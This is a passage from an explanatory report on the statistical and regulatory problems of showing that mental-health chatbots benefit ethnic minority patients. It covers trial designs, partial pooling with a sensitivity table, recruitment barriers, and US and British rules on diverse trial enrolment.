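Researchers can also test whether the chatbot benefits the minority nearly as much as the majority. If "nearly as much" means a benefit less than 0.25 smaller, the study needs as many people as one designed to detect a difference of 0.25, which is about 5,600 if the minority makes up 10% of the sample.

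Poor execution makes it easier to show non-inferiority. If patients ignore both services, their outcomes will look similar and the chatbot will be judged non-inferior. In BRIDGE, about 70% of patients in each group never started the service, which left little room for a difference between the groups. Adding a third group that gets no service would show whether the trial could have detected one.

### Combining individual records from many trials

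Pooling 25 trials like the 200-person one would give a sample of 500 minority participants. The combined estimate of the effect on those participants would have a margin of error of 0.18, and researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 between groups. They would have to obtain the trials' individual participant records, because published papers rarely give results by ethnicity.

Analysts who combine trials should compare minority with majority participants within each trial and then average those differences. Suppose the trials with the most minority participants compared a chatbot with a waiting list, while the others compared it with a workbook. If analysts put everyone in one table, the chatbot would seem to work better for minorities only because it was tested against a weaker alternative in those trials.

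Combining trials costs less than running a new one, but it can't recover data that nobody collected. Most of the internet therapy trials outside the United States did not report race. The five British trials that Hall and colleagues compared with national figures had only 18 Black participants in total, so their combined standard error would be 0.47, slightly larger than that for the 20 minority participants in the hypothetical trial. Combined trials may also have tested different chatbots, in which case their average result would not describe any product that a patient can use.

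### Partial pooling in the 200-person trial

Partial pooling makes a small group's estimate more precise by also using data from other groups. Suppose the 200-person trial finds an effect of 0.1 among its 20 minority participants, with a standard error of 0.45, and an effect of 0.5 among the majority. For simplicity, assume the majority effect is known.

The analyst also has to assume how much the true effects differ between groups. If that difference typically has a standard deviation of 0.2, the majority result is itself evidence about the minority effect, with an error of 0.2. The analyst then averages the two pieces of evidence and weights each by 1 divided by its squared error:

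- The minority participants' own result, 0.1, gets a weight of 1/0.45², or 4.9.
- The majority result, 0.5, gets a weight of 1/0.2², or 25.

The pooled estimate is (4.9 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.5)/29.9, or about 0.43. Its standard error is 1/√29.9, or 0.18, so the margin is 0.36 instead of 0.88. The interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.79, which is entirely above zero, so with pooling the chatbot seems to help minority patients.

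That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 0.2:

| Assumed standard deviation of the difference | Pooled minority estimate | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | ±0.19 | 0.29 to 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | ±0.36 | 0.08 to 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | ±0.59 | −0.26 to 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | ±0.77 | −0.57 to 0.96 |
| No pooling | 0.10 | ±0.88 | −0.78 to 0.98 |

An analyst who assumes 0.4 instead of 0.2 can no longer rule out that the chatbot does nothing for minority patients, or harms them. The 20 minority participants contribute very little to the second row, which assumes 0.2. Without them, the result would be 0.5 with a margin of 0.39, only 0.03 wider than with them. Allowing for the majority's standard error of 0.15 changes the second-row result to about 0.41 with a margin of 0.43, so the interval just includes zero.

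Pooling can also hide a lack of benefit for minority patients. If the chatbot had no effect on them, the pooled estimate with the 0.2 assumption would still average about 0.42. With 500 minority participants, however, their own data would largely determine the estimate. An observed effect of 0.1 would give a pooled estimate of 0.17, with a margin of error of 0.16.

Partial pooling is still useful because the unpooled estimate of 0.1 is also unreliable. But two groups in one trial cannot show how much effects typically differ between groups. Analysts can estimate that from many trials with several groups each. Until someone does this for chatbots, a team should choose its assumption about how much effects differ before seeing the data, and publish a table like this one.

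### Getting minority participants into studies

All of these designs depend on minority patients taking part or appearing in the records. *Enablers and barriers of clinical trial participation in adult patients*, a review of 43 studies, describes obstacles among both health workers and patients. Some health workers never invite patients they assume would not be "ideal candidates", and some find recruiting minority patients more work. Patients mention unstable jobs, childcare, transport and not hearing about trials. In one of the studies, African American participants worried about data privacy, and Hispanic participants worried that taking part could affect their health insurance or immigration status. A chatbot trial can remove the need to travel, but it could make the worries about data worse.

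The reviewed articles most prominently recommend patient navigators or community liaisons, who guide people through joining a trial. They also recommend translating materials and involving communities in writing them. US researchers have tried practical help since the 1990s, when *NIH Applicants Adapt to Study Population Inclusion Guidelines*, in The Scientist, described teams that paid bus fares, bought lunch and opened satellite clinics.

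Digital tools are a less certain way to recruit minority participants. Kasahara, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Digital technologies used in clinical trial recruitment and enrollment*, reviewed 21 articles on tools such as social media, apps and automated messages, and found little evidence that any particular one helps.

Choosing where to recruit is probably more reliable. Safety-net health systems, which treat many uninsured and minority patients in the United States, are obvious places for chatbot trials. But *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* (2026) notes that they often lack the research staff and money to run trials. A sponsor recruiting there may have to pay for the staff. Most of the 43 studies were American and 20 concerned cancer trials, so they are weaker evidence about recruiting British patients to test an app.

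### The US law of 1993

Since 1993, Congress has required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to include minority participants in the clinical research it conducts or supports. The statute, *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical research* in the U.S. Code, also requires NIH to ensure that trials allow a "valid analysis" of whether a treatment affects minority groups differently. Researchers may not exclude minorities from a trial because of cost, but may do so if including them would be inappropriate for their health or the purpose of the research.

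The rule is still binding. NIH revised its policy in 2025, mainly to change terminology, and described it as "substantially unchanged" (NIH, 2025). It still publishes data on the race and ethnicity of participants in the research it funds, including for the latest year (NIH, 2026).

The weakness lies in the definition of "valid analysis". NIH's *Revision* (2025) defines it as an unbiased assessment, one that would be right on average, and adds that it need not have high statistical power. The duties of a large trial depend on earlier evidence:

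- If earlier studies strongly support an ethnic difference in the effect, the trial must have a separate main question, and enough participants, for each group.
- If they strongly support no difference, the team need not select participants by ethnicity.
- If they support neither, the trial must include minority participants and analyse their results, but without high power.

Chatbots clearly belong in the last category. The 200-person trial with 20 minority participants could therefore satisfy the rule, provided it assigned them at random and analysed them properly. It might even be exempt from the analysis requirement, which NIH applies to trials that usually have several hundred participants or more. If a larger trial finds no ethnic difference, NIH accepts a brief statement of that result in a publication, which can lead readers to mistake a lack of statistical power for equal benefit.

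In 2016 Congress told NIH to clarify when studies should be able to detect differences between groups, including when no earlier study had found any. It also required teams to submit the results of their valid analyses to the public trial registry. This second change is useful because researchers can combine small unbiased estimates that are of little use alone.

### The US law of 2022 and the FDA's guidance

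The 1993 law does not cover trials that companies pay for themselves. In December 2022 Congress passed a law requiring drug and device makers to send the FDA diversity action plans for their late-stage and other pivotal trials. The plans must set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, according to RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*. But the 2022 law gave the FDA no power to order further studies when a trial misses its goals, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Required Under US Funding Bill*.

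The FDA published its draft guidance, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations*, in June 2024. In January 2025, days after President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programmes, the agency removed the draft without explanation, according to AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials*. A court order later forced the government to restore the page, which now carries a notice that the administration rejects it. The guidance is still a draft marked "not for implementation".

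The duty to submit a plan applies only to studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, as the legal news site JD Supra explains. DiAngelo (2025), in *Status check*, noted that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told senators he would finalise the guidance if he became health secretary. By late 2026 the FDA had not done so, which meant that no company had to submit a plan yet, even though the law was in force.

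In December 2025 the FDA did finish a different document, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025). It recommends broader eligibility rules and easier participation, but it covers only trials of drugs and biological products. *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the word "diversity" was dropped. Its more serious criticism is that the FDA does not explain how it would distinguish a real difference between ethnic groups from chance.

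### British guidance and the STANDING Together recommendations

The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a British public funder, paid for the INCLUDE project, which proposed a framework for bringing underserved groups into trials. The framework has no legal force. The project began in late 2020, and *Enablers and barriers of clinical trial participation in adult patients* describes its long-term effect as still unknown. The ethnicity figures the NIHR published in 2022 cannot show that effect because they cover trials that started between 2007 and 2017.

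STANDING Together deals with the data behind AI tools instead of trial recruitment. A group of 194 people from 25 countries voted on its draft recommendations, and a meeting of 26 people then kept only those that at least 70% of them voted for (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, 2024). Of the 29 they kept, 18 concern how to document a dataset (HTN, *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations*, 2025), and the rest concern how developers use it.

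Alderman and colleagues recommend that dataset compilers disclose who is missing, and that developers test how a tool performs across groups that may have worse health outcomes. These recommendations are voluntary. They also warn that small groups can disappear from the data when compilers merge them into "other" or "mixed", or delete people who don't fit a category. Documentation would show who is missing but would not add them to the dataset.

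None of these rules obliges a company that sells a consumer chatbot to show how well it works for each ethnic group:

| Rule | Covers | Binding in late 2026? | Consumer chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law of 1993 | Clinical research that NIH conducts or supports | Yes | Only if NIH supports a study of one |
| US law of 2022 | Pivotal trials of drugs and devices | Yes, but the duty to submit plans has not begun | Only if the maker tests one as a medical device |
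| FDA guidance of December 2025 | Trials of drugs and biological products | No | No |
| INCLUDE | UK trials | No | Researchers may apply it to a trial of one |
| STANDING Together | Datasets for AI health tools | No | Developers may follow it |

Regulators usually decide whether software is a medical device based on its maker's intended use. A company can therefore offer a general chatbot without presenting it as a treatment, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The recommendations by Alderman and colleagues cover data from freely available consumer apps, so developers could choose to apply them to a chatbot.

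### Objections to requiring more

Researchers and companies object most often to the cost. In 1994, a committee of the US National Academies worried about the expense and feasibility of the 1993 law. AI companies have even less incentive to run larger trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe how investors reward regulatory clearance and insurers may pay for a cleared device without evidence that it improves health. A larger trial also takes longer, and the chatbot may be obsolete by the time it ends. If the tool works, patients go without its benefits while they wait for the evidence.

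These are good reasons not to demand 5,600 participants for every chatbot, but weaker reasons against the cheaper designs. Services rarely all launch a product on the same day, so choosing the order by lottery adds little delay. Combining existing trials costs far less than recruiting thousands of new participants. It would also be reasonable to ask for more evidence about a chatbot that handles suicidal users than about one that books appointments.

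Critics also object that race is a crude stand-in for the factors that change a tool's effect. Some research staff and clinicians in the review of 43 studies thought that education or income, not race, determined who joined trials. For a chatbot, reading ability or trust may matter more than ethnicity, so researchers should recruit for those factors too. Doing so may also carry less legal risk in the United States, where *Achieving Representation in Cardiovascular Device Clinical Research* (2026) describes growing legal scrutiny of enrolment by demographic group.

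But leaving out ethnicity altogether would be a mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the program for allocating extra care only because they knew which patients were Black. Alderman and colleagues add that some algorithms can infer race from data that do not mention it. Removing the label may therefore leave the unequal treatment in place and make it impossible to detect.

Reporting detailed results for small groups can also compromise privacy. If a clinic reports that one of its two Bangladeshi chatbot users had a mental health crisis, neighbours may be able to guess who it was. Data holders often withhold small counts or merge groups, which protects individuals but removes the groups from the evidence again. The provider in Rollwage and colleagues' study withheld the ethnicity of patients who had not used the chatbot for a similar reason. A better compromise is to let approved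 analysts work on full records in a secure system and publish only results combined across many clinics. Patients who fear that their data could reach immigration officials may still refuse to share it, and researchers' promises may not reassure them.

The last complaint about representation rules is that a trial can match the census exactly and still provide almost no evidence about a group that makes up 5% of its participants. *Strategies for enhancing participation of underrepresented patient populations in cancer clinical trials* (2026) reports that when companies with good recruitment records were asked what counts as adequate representation, one called it "a million-dollar question". In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA accepted that trials might need to enroll some groups above their share of the population, but it told Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment* that it would not run statistical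 tests on subgroups.

Proportional recruitment has other benefits. It gives minority patients a fair chance to try new treatments and supplies records for later pooling. Even with a handful of participants, it can expose practical problems, such as a questionnaire that people misunderstand. But to learn whether a chatbot works for a minority group, a regulator would do better to ask each company, before the trial begins, for the margin of error it expects in that group. For the 200-person trial, that figure would be 0.88.
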